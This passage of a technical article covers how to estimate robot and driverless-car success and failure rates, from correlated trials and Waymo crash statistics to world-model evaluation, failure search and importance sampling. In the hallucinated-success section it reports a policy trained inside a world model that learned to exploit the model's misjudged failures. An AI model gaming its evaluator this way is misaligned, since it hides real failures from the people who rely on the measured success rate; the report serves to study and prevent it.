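All of these calculations require independent runs. GS and colleagues could ensure this in a simulator by resetting it and drawing a new starting state and new noise for each run. On a real arm, runs from the same morning share a camera position, a calibration and perhaps the same sunlight. Statisticians correct for this dependence by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each session and ρ is the correlation between them. If the warehouse's tests consisted of 20 sessions of ten runs with a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs would count as about 71 independent runs. The lower bound would drop from 90.5% to about 87%, which is too low to support the claim. For the same reason, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends basing a claim about unfamiliar objects on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs.

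Stopping a test when the results look good also weakens the evidence. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 95%, right at the limit of Jiang and Yang's standard. If the testers calculate the approval probability once, after 100 runs, they approve the policy 3.7% of the time. If they check after every run and stop as soon as the probability reaches 95%, they approve it 7.8% of the time, because each check is another chance to approve it by luck. In a Bayesian analysis with the right prior, the approval probability depends only on the results, not on why the testers stopped. However, Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves bad controllers in repeated trials.

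To stop early, testers can use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold each time they check the results so that the overall error rate stays at the chosen level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides one for comparing two policies, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial-progress scores. If testers deliberately concentrate on difficult conditions, the raw failure rate will be too high and needs a different correction.

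A test result no longer applies once the policy is retrained, even if the training was meant to improve it. Jiang and Yang saved a copy of one landing controller after every million steps of training and tested each frozen copy. The success rate was 94.1% after 7 million steps, 87.2% after 8 million and 95.7% after 10 million. Picking the copy with the best score tends to overstate its true success rate, so the chosen copy needs a fresh test. If ten copies all had a true rate of 90% and each had 100 test runs, the best score would average about 94%.

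A measured success rate can be furthest off when conditions change. In a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues' best policy failed in 2.9% of runs, with an upper bound of 3.3%. When they added noise to its observations, scaled to 5% of their range, it failed in 38.9%. The original bound, based on 10,000 runs, was correct and very precise, but it did not show how often the policy would fail with noise.

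### Rare harm on the road

Some failures of learned systems, such as fatal crashes of driverless cars, are too rare to measure in an ordinary test. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to travel 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

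The argument had precedents in aerospace. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND paper cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had written on the subject almost 25 years earlier. The paper still shaped the debate about cars, and for years the required distance looked out of reach. Philip Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, wrote that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles, when each company had driven about 5 million in San Francisco.

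Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where about 58 would be expected at the human rate. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% upper bound on a count of 3 is 7.8, which would still be a reduction of 87%. For deaths, even a perfect record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's test, because the human rate in their calculation would produce only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

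Much of the dispute is about the comparison with human drivers. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman objects to counting only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault. A car that brakes unexpectedly might cause another driver to hit it from behind, and its passengers would be hurt whoever was at fault. This is a fair objection to some safety claims, but Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* matches vehicle types, road types and locations to make the comparison more equivalent. Some differences remain. For example, a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no passengers to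 injure.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since supported the general finding. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. According to TechSpot, the researchers left out minor crashes, which robotaxi companies must report but human drivers often don't. A single national figure would be a poor forecast for a new city because the results varied widely. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

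Koopman's stronger objections are that it will take years to know the effect on safety at scale, and that Waymo's results would not apply to other companies even if they were accurate. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, from a newsletter he co-writes, adds that every software update, equipment change or new service area can weaken predictions from past data. This is the retraining problem again, since Waymo drove the 271 million miles with many versions of the software. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes testing in simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and a separate onboard system that checks each planned path. Both safeguards could catch a bad update, but the mileage alone isn't enough to tell how reliably they would.

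In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into real problems. The zero-failure rule supports this. If a fault has never appeared in 271 million miles, its rate is probably below one in 90 million miles, so a fleet that drives a billion miles a year could still encounter it up to 11 times a year.

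## Replacing physical trials with simulators and learned world models

Software can run a policy the tens of thousands of times needed to show that failures are rare, without wearing out a robot's gripper. However, it is hard to know how far a success rate measured in software applies to the real robot.

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations, and somebody has to build each scene. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) reproduced a robot arm at a table in simulation. They matched the positions of the robot and its cameras, scanned the background, copied the table's texture and made 3D models of about 120 objects from photographs.

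A world model is a neural network trained on video to predict what the robot's cameras will record next, given the robot's actions. It needs no 3D models, so a photograph of a warehouse shelf is enough to start a simulated run. But it doesn't enforce the laws of physics, and objects in the predicted video sometimes duplicate or vanish when the gripper touches them.

### Running a trial inside a world model

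*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and outputs an action. The world model generates the images that should follow, the policy uses them to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. A judge watches the generated video and decides whether the policy completed the task. The share of successful videos is the estimated success rate. To check such estimates, *PiL-World* (2026) starts a real run and a generated run from the same image, with the same instruction and frozen policy.

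The judge can be a person or a vision-language model. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models, which agreed on 90.1% of the videos, and an expert settled the rest. People who checked a sample of the verdicts on which the models agreed confirmed 97% of them. Even if a judge misread only 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a true success rate of 94% would appear as 89.6% (0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 5%), and the warehouse arm would seem to miss its 90% standard.

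Generated video also doesn't show contact force directly, so a push that exceeds the warehouse's force limit can look just like a gentle one. A success rate judged from such video is therefore closer to a completion rate than to a rate of safe success. A physics simulator calculates contact forces, although their accuracy depends on settings such as friction.

### Closed-loop tests and replays

In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses its actions in response to the generated images. In a replay, researchers give the world model actions the policy already took elsewhere and check whether the generated video ends the same way as the original run.

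Replay is an easier test because the actions are already recorded, so a faulty image can't change them. The recorded actions also contain clues to the outcome that aren't available before a run. For example, if the arm missed a bin and reached for it again, the recording includes the second reach. Replay is a good way to test a world model's physics, but it shows less about predicting success in advance because it requires a policy that has already acted.

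Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, trained a world model on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects as a vision-language model suggested things to try. They then ran closed-loop tests of 18 policies of widely varying quality, each in 20 real runs and 50 generated by the world model. The correlation between the real and generated success rates was 0.88. This may be close to the highest correlation possible with so few runs, because 20 real runs leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points in each policy's measured success rate. If the policies' true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect world model would be expected to reach only about 0.91.

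*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.983, from replaying recorded actions in a world model. Six policies had each attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots. The researchers gave their world model, HF-WM, the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The estimated success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90.

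Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also used replay in *DreamTrue*, but took their true outcomes from a physics simulator instead of a real robot. Four VLAs each attempted 60 scenes, for 240 runs. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, their world model's success rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. Each combination had only ten runs, so a single wrong verdict could shift its rate by 10 points.

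### Hallucinated success

Of the 240 real runs, 144 failed and 96 succeeded. Ctrl-World's videos showed 26 of the failures as successes and 13 of the successes as failures, so its overall success rate was 5.4 percentage points too high. The newer model's videos showed 12 false successes and 11 false failures. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 0.4 points too high even though 23 of its 240 outcomes were wrong.

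In a typical false success, which researchers call hallucinated success, the gripper closes on nothing and the object rises anyway. This probably happens because the training videos are mostly recordings of people successfully guiding a robot through a task, so they rarely show a gripper missing an object. Yin and colleagues found that it was the most common error in the models they trained on human-collected data. A false success can only happen in a run that should have failed, so there are more opportunities for one when the policy is weak. Li and colleagues found that Ctrl-World's overestimates were clearest at low success rates.

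One remedy is to record more failures, such as the missed grasps, slips and collisions in the robot play that Yin and colleagues included in their training data. Another is to create failures artificially. Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that the gripper might end up in the wrong place. They then had the world model generate several videos of each altered movement and rewarded it for those that a second network rated as plausible. In 160 test cases with altered movements, this extra training cut the share of videos with a physically implausible interaction from 48% to 6%. Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM in a similar way. Before that training, one of its videos showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had let go.

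Hallucinated success is a particular problem when the same world model is used to train and test a policy. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve policies inside a world model built from human demonstrations. The model misidentified some failures, the policy learned to exploit those errors, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Testing the policy in the same model would probably not have revealed the decline.

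### The right success rate with the wrong failures

*WorldFailBench*, a closed-loop test published in October 2026, gave much less encouraging results. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models on 20 simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin. Five policies attempted each task 50 times in the original simulator, for 5,000 reference runs. For each task, the researchers correlated the policies' success rates in the simulator with those in the world model, then averaged the correlations over the tasks. The best model, DW05, scored 0.597. A second round of simulator runs scored 0.942 against the first, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

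Ctrl-World scored only 0.173 in this test. In Li and colleagues' replay, which also used RoboTwin tasks, its correlation was 0.860. The two studies used different policies and different selections of tasks, so they are not directly comparable. The replay also removed the effects of Ctrl-World's own faulty images, and it pooled easy and hard tasks, so a model could score well just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. I expect these last two differences raised the replay score, although neither study measured by how much.

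Agreement was even worse on how policies failed. Experts labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong, such as grasping or placing. DW05's correlation for these stages was 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the repeated simulator runs. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, 66% of its simulator runs failed at grasping the smallest block and 16% at placing it. In videos from the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on those videos would have tried to improve placing, although grasping failed more often in the simulator.

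Only 2 of the warehouse arm's 12 failures were unsafe. A world model could predict the right number of failures but the wrong kinds, and so badly misestimate how many are dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce sudden drops in success. They found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. The seven models made 420 predictions for these pairs, and 400 of them (95.2%) understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of only 20 points, four predicted an increase, and one predicted no change.

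Because the researchers selected pairs with large changes, the models had more room to understate a change than to overstate it. But the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. When an object had moved, the best model identified the harder scene in only 68.5% of pairs. A warehouse that had checked a world model's predictions only in bright light would have little reason to trust the model's predicted success rate for dim light, where the real arm does 20 points worse.

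### Correlation and agreement in level

Simulated success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. Suppose the warehouse has four candidate policies and a simulator that overstates each one's success rate by 15 points. That error would not lower the correlation.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Meets the 90% standard in simulation? | Meets it in reality? |
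|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | No | No |
| B | 60% | 75% | No | No |
| C | 70% | 85% | No | No |
| D | 80% | 95% | Yes | No |

The correlation is exactly 1 because it depends only on how far each number is from its column's average, and adding 15 to every number in a column doesn't change those distances. The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, but a manager who relied on it would approve policy D expecting 5 failures in 100 runs and get 20. More simulated runs wouldn't help. After 10,000 runs, the 95% range for policy D would be 94.6% to 95.4%, while its real success rate is 80%.

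A milder version of this happened in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), where two world models made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, although one preserved the differences between three policies better than the other. With only five real runs per policy and task, the size of the overstatement is uncertain. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), increasing the number of simulated starting positions to 200 narrowed the confidence intervals and made the correlation with real success rates more stable. Extra simulated runs reduce the error due to chance, but a constant overstatement would remain.

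Ranking policies is enough for some purposes. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes WorldEval, which uses generated video to rank policies, including versions of one policy saved at different points in training. A developer could use such a ranking to choose which version to test on the real robot. Deciding whether to release a policy also requires knowing its actual success rate, which must be measured in real runs.

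### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of run in a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of reliable measurements to correct a large set of cheap predictions. The tester runs the policy in n real scenes and in a simulated copy of each. These are the pairs. The tester also runs it in N further simulated scenes. If Y is the real score in a scene and f the simulated score, the estimate of the real average is

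(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

where the first sum covers the extra simulated scenes and the second covers the pairs. The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average gap between reality and simulation. (SureSim's main version includes the paired scenes in the simulated average too, which makes little difference when N is large.)

Suppose the tester runs policy D in 60 pairs of simulated and real trials. The simulated arm succeeds in 57 and the real arm in 48, so the correction is (48 − 57)/60, or −15 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 95% of 10,000 extra simulated runs, the corrected estimate is 80%.

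The 48 real successes in 60 runs already gave 80%, so the simulated runs are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is roughly Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the real average alone. With enough simulated runs, the first term almost disappears. The simulator then helps if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), that is, if the gap between simulation and reality varies less from scene to scene than the real results do.

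Here Var(Y) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points for 60 real runs. If the simulated arm succeeds in every scene where the real one does, plus nine others, Var(Y − f) is 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275 and the standard error falls to 4.6 points. Matching that without the simulator would take about 75 real runs. If instead only the simulated arm succeeds in 12 scenes and only the real arm in 3, the totals are still 57 simulated and 48 real successes, but Var(Y − f) rises to 0.2275 and the standard error to 6.2 points, which is worse than using the real runs alone. The simulator's perfect correlation across policies does not rule this out, because the method depends on the correlation across scenes for a single policy.

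Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with 60 pairs at a time. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. One of the two policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, a VLA they had trained further on seven objects.

| Test | Correlation across pairs | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
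| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings are smaller than the variances suggest, partly because SureSim's confidence intervals must allow for differences between two scores, which range from −1 to 1, while a single score ranges only from 0 to 1. In the second test, the intervals stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations because by then nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

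The last row is the most worrying for deployment. Without the hardest starting position, π0's average real score was 0.98, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to explain. Scores will often vary this little for policies that are nearly ready for use. The warehouse arm succeeds 94% of the time, so its Var(Y) is only 0.056. A simulator that showed success in every scene would leave that variance unchanged. To reduce it, the simulator would have to show failures in mostly the same scenes as the real arm, which hallucinated success makes difficult.

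Researchers can make pairing more informative without extra real runs. For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues simulated 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around it and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of luck in a single simulated run. They also used the same random seed for the policy in the real and simulated runs.

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the conditions of use, that the tester chooses at random which ones to run for real, and that the same method turns every scene into its simulated version. The experiment only approximated these conditions. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulated objects came from a software library. In the second test, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library's objects. Putting these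 averages into the formula gives about 0.78, while the average real score was 0.825. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the library's objects may also have been harder to handle, and the correction can't remove that kind of error. A warehouse could avoid the problem by photographing a random sample of its own shelves and simulating only those.

*Beyond Binary Success* has since used the same kind of correction to evaluate fine manipulation with partial-progress scores.

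### Using simulators without matched pairs

Some real scenes are hard to copy into a simulator. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that a simulator can be useful without copying the scene closely, provided it gives some indication of the next real result. They treat its output as advice to a gambler. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use this idea to construct a confidence interval that doesn't require paired simulated and real trials.

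The method tests every possible value of the real success rate. To test the claim that policy D succeeds 90% of the time, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim before each real run. If a set of simulators predicts a lower rate, the gambler bets on failure. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9 after a success and by 1.9 after a failure. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the gambler expects no profit, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. If the gambler reaches $20, the tester rejects the 90% claim. The values not rejected form a 95% confidence interval. Policy D's true rate is 80%, so rejecting 90% with this bet would typically take about 70 real runs.

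The simulators affect only the size and direction of the bets, and real results determine whether each bet gains or loses money. Simulators whose predictions fit those results gain influence over later bets. If all the simulators are poor, the bets are poor and the interval stays wide, but it still contains the true rate with at least the stated probability. This guarantee holds even if the tester checks the results after every run and stops at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. In Chen and Weng's experiments, which included real robot tests, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real runs.

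## Searching for the conditions in which the policy fails

A good policy fails rarely, so it takes many random test runs to learn how it fails. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 random runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

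Failures also tend to cluster. Nine of the warehouse arm's 12 failures happened in dim light, although only a fifth of its runs did. A failure search uses the results so far to choose the conditions for the next run, so that more runs test conditions where the policy might fail. Depending on its design, the search can produce a map of risky conditions, the most likely way to fail, or a varied collection of failures.

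Spreading runs evenly over all conditions can also be wasteful, because the policy fails every time in many of them. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied 25 numbers that set the objects' positions, the camera, the light and the colours in LIBERO scenes. They looked for scenes in which a policy succeeded at least once and failed at least once in four runs. Sampling 800 scenes evenly found an average of 179 such scenes for one VLA, 29 for another and none for a third, mostly because the policies failed all four runs.

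### Mapping the failure boundary

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses two rounds of simulated runs to map where a robot arm starts to fail at picking up and placing objects. The map covers eight conditions: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, balance and placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions.

The first round spread 10,000 runs evenly over the range of each condition, and the arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition, such as mass, into ten bins and kept the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%. The second round placed another 10,000 runs within these narrower ranges, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects. The arm succeeded in 63.9% of the runs in this round.

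Kim then fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of conditions into a probability, to all 20,000 runs. In a version with only friction μ and mass m in kilograms, the probability of success P is given by

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm.

The failure boundary is where P is 50%. The left side is then zero, and solving for μ gives

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

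A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 to reach the boundary, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula.) Above about 1.4 kg, even the highest friction tested, 1.2, is not enough.

A 50% boundary helps engineers see what causes failures, but a warehouse that requires 90% success needs a stricter one. By the same formula, a 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 1.04 to reach 90%. Kim also suggests separate operating limits, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. Each limit is based on one condition alone, so an object just inside these two limits would have a predicted success rate of only 33%.

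A model fitted to all eight conditions had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.754 for one fitted to the first round alone. Kim attributes the improvement to the runs near the boundary, but the better model was also fitted to twice as much data.

The last step is a pass-or-fail test on 68 fixed scenarios. To pass, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of runs, have no collisions, and drop the object in at most 3% of runs. Its average time can be at most 1.1 times a baseline's, and its rate of missed grasps at most 1.2 times. A policy with no collisions in 68 runs could still have a collision rate as high as 4.3% (the 95% upper bound).

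None of the seven VLAs in this test succeeded in any scenario. One of them, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a group of LIBERO tasks after further training. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the two simulators' images, physics and objects. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible. But such a controller presumably doesn't use camera images, so its success doesn't rule out a mistake in how the test connected the VLAs to the simulator, like those reported in *vla-eval*.

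The failure map describes a scripted controller, not a learned policy, and Kim has not yet checked it on a real robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that failures found in simulators often don't occur on the real system. Their method uses a few real results to correct the simulator's predictions, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real tests.

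### Likely failures and varied failures

Some failures depend on a sequence of events during the run. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The tester supplies a model of how probable each disturbance is.

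At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. It gets a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward. Suppose the warehouse arm drops a bin if the lights flicker (1 in 100) and the bin then slips (1 in 50), or if something knocks the arm hard (1 in 1,000). The flicker and slip together have a probability of 1 in 5,000. Before the bonus, their total reward is −8.5 and the knock's is −6.9, so the adversary will choose the knock.

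Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

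Some failures were useful to the system's developers. In several three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received the same instruction, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, a problem the developers already knew about and were working on. Other failures occurred only when pilots flew in ways they almost never do.

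The method needs only a simulator, not knowledge of the system's internal workings, so it can also test learned policies. It is still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers it as a way to test ships' systems. The method can take many simulations, so *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first searches in a simulator that takes less computation, then uses the results to guide the search in a more realistic one.

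Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. But this limit applies to each failure separately. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, a thousand equally likely sequences would add up to one failure in a thousand runs. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure.

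The search often keeps finding the same kind of failure, or failures that no system could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with VLAs, where a search that only maximised failures kept returning to a few arrangements of the scene. Their search groups scenes by the activity they produce inside the policy's network at the start of a run, and gives more credit for failures in groups where it has found few. It found more varied failures for all three VLAs. For π0.5, which succeeded in 98.4% of standard runs, it also found more of the scenes they wanted than the search that only maximised failures.

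### Predicting failures from edited images

Predictive red teaming tries to find a policy's weaknesses without running it in the new conditions, even in a simulator. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) start with photographs from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image-editing model changes one thing in each photograph, such as the colour of the light, and a vision-language model discards edits that don't match the requested change.

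The researchers then feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of ordinary images. They count an image as abnormal if this distance is above a threshold, which they set so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's usual failure rate, about 35% here. The predicted success rate in the new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 60 of 100 edited images are abnormal, the predicted success rate is 40%.

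Researchers checked the predictions for two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions, in more than 500 runs on a real arm. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The rank correlations between predicted and real success rates were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. One policy's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table height changed, but barely moved when a person stood nearby. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter more.

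Much of the 19-point error probably came from the method, because each real success rate came from about 20 runs, and chance in those runs would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. Majumdar and colleagues suggest instead that chance would produce errors of roughly the size they found. I would use the method to decide which conditions to test first, but I would still run the tests.

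The method also assumes that unfamiliar images lead to failure, which isn't always true, and it can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show. For the warehouse arm, it could test the effect of dim light but not of a heavier load inside a closed bin.

Even so, the predictions were useful for training. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where predicted performance was worst and trained one of the policies further. Its success rate in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its previous level.

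### From a search to a failure rate

A search for failures tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, so its raw failure rate is not the failure rate in use. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of runs in difficult scenes found by random changes, 55.0% in those found by the failure-maximising search and 38.0% in those found by their own search. In Kim's tests, the arm succeeded in 33.3% of runs in the first round, 63.9% in the second and 48.6% overall. None of these figures predicts the success rate in a particular factory. Even Kim's first round weighted all conditions equally, though some may be rare there.

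The failure rate in a search can be much higher than the rate in other simulated tests. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters they searched, but they also cite a test of a later version of ACAS X in which near-collisions occurred in about 0.017% of about six million simulated encounters.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) defines the weight as w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often conditions x occur in use and q(x) is how often the search tests them. If F is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

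(1/N) Σ w(x) F.

Suppose the warehouse arm's developers add 200 runs in dim light to their original 200 test runs, and 45 of the new runs fail. They now have 57 failures in 400 runs, a raw failure rate of 14.25%. The weights correct this rate for the extra runs in dim light.

| Light | Share in use (p) | Test runs | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
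| Bright | 80% | 160 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Dim | 20% | 240 | 60% | 1/3 | 54 | 18 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 100% | | 57 | 24 |

The estimate is 24/400, or 6%, the same as in the original test. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 for 400 runs in the usual mix. The reduction is small because the arm's failures are not very rare. If the warehouse later has a different mix of lighting conditions, the developers can change p and recalculate without running the arm again.

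The method works only if the search tests every condition in which failures can occur, and it works badly if some of those conditions get very few runs. Suppose only 10 of the 400 runs had been in bright light. Each bright run would have a weight of 32, so a single bright failure would add 8 percentage points to the estimate. With no bright failures, which has a probability of about 83%, the estimate would be around 4.5%, and with one it would be around 12.5%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a search can find many more failures and still give a poor estimate because it neglects some of the likely ones.

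He and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a real robot arm failed to put a banana on a plate. A small model scored starting positions for risk, and the researchers tested 50 of them, choosing risky ones more often. The weighted failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%, but the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 12.4. The interval came from repeatedly resampling the same 50 runs, so it can't account for a type of failure that never occurred in them.

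### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They explain that either none was possible from the starting position or the search missed one, and the result doesn't show which. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that the model has no failures, but it becomes impractical for large, complex systems.

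A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety, especially if the same search has found failures in similar policies. Testers could check that it can detect failures by running it on a policy with a known fault. But it doesn't provide a numerical bound on the failure rate, as random runs do. After 3,200 random runs without a failure, the zero-failure rule puts the failure rate below about 0.09% with 95% confidence. The rule doesn't apply to 3,200 runs chosen by a search, because the search may have steered the runs away from the conditions in which the policy fails.

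A compromise is to choose some of the runs at random from the expected conditions of use. He et al. mix random choices into their search so that every candidate condition has some chance of being selected. If a tenth of the 3,200 runs were random and none of those 320 failed, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.9%. This bound is ten times as high as the one from 3,200 random runs, but the other 2,880 runs can be used for the search.

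## Forecasting a single run with a model of the world

The warehouse arm succeeds in 94% of its test runs, but a manager deciding whether to send it for the next bin needs an estimate for that bin. One way to get this is to simulate the coming run many times from its actual starting state and count the successes. Researchers use video world models in a similar way to estimate average success rates, but errors on different runs can cancel out in an average, which can't happen in a forecast for one run.

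### Simulating the run from its first state

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, set out the basic method. They first trained a world model on recordings of a machine taking random actions, so that the model would learn how the machine moves whatever its task. To forecast a run, their program observes the real state once, at the start, and does everything else inside the model:

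1. The policy chooses an action for the current state.
2. The world model generates a possible next state, partly at random.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the task ends or time runs out.
4. The program simulates N complete runs in this way, all from the same first state.
5. The estimated probability of success is the fraction of simulated runs that meet the user's criterion.

If 80 of 100 simulated runs succeed, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The standard error accounts for chance variation between runs but not for mistakes in the world model.

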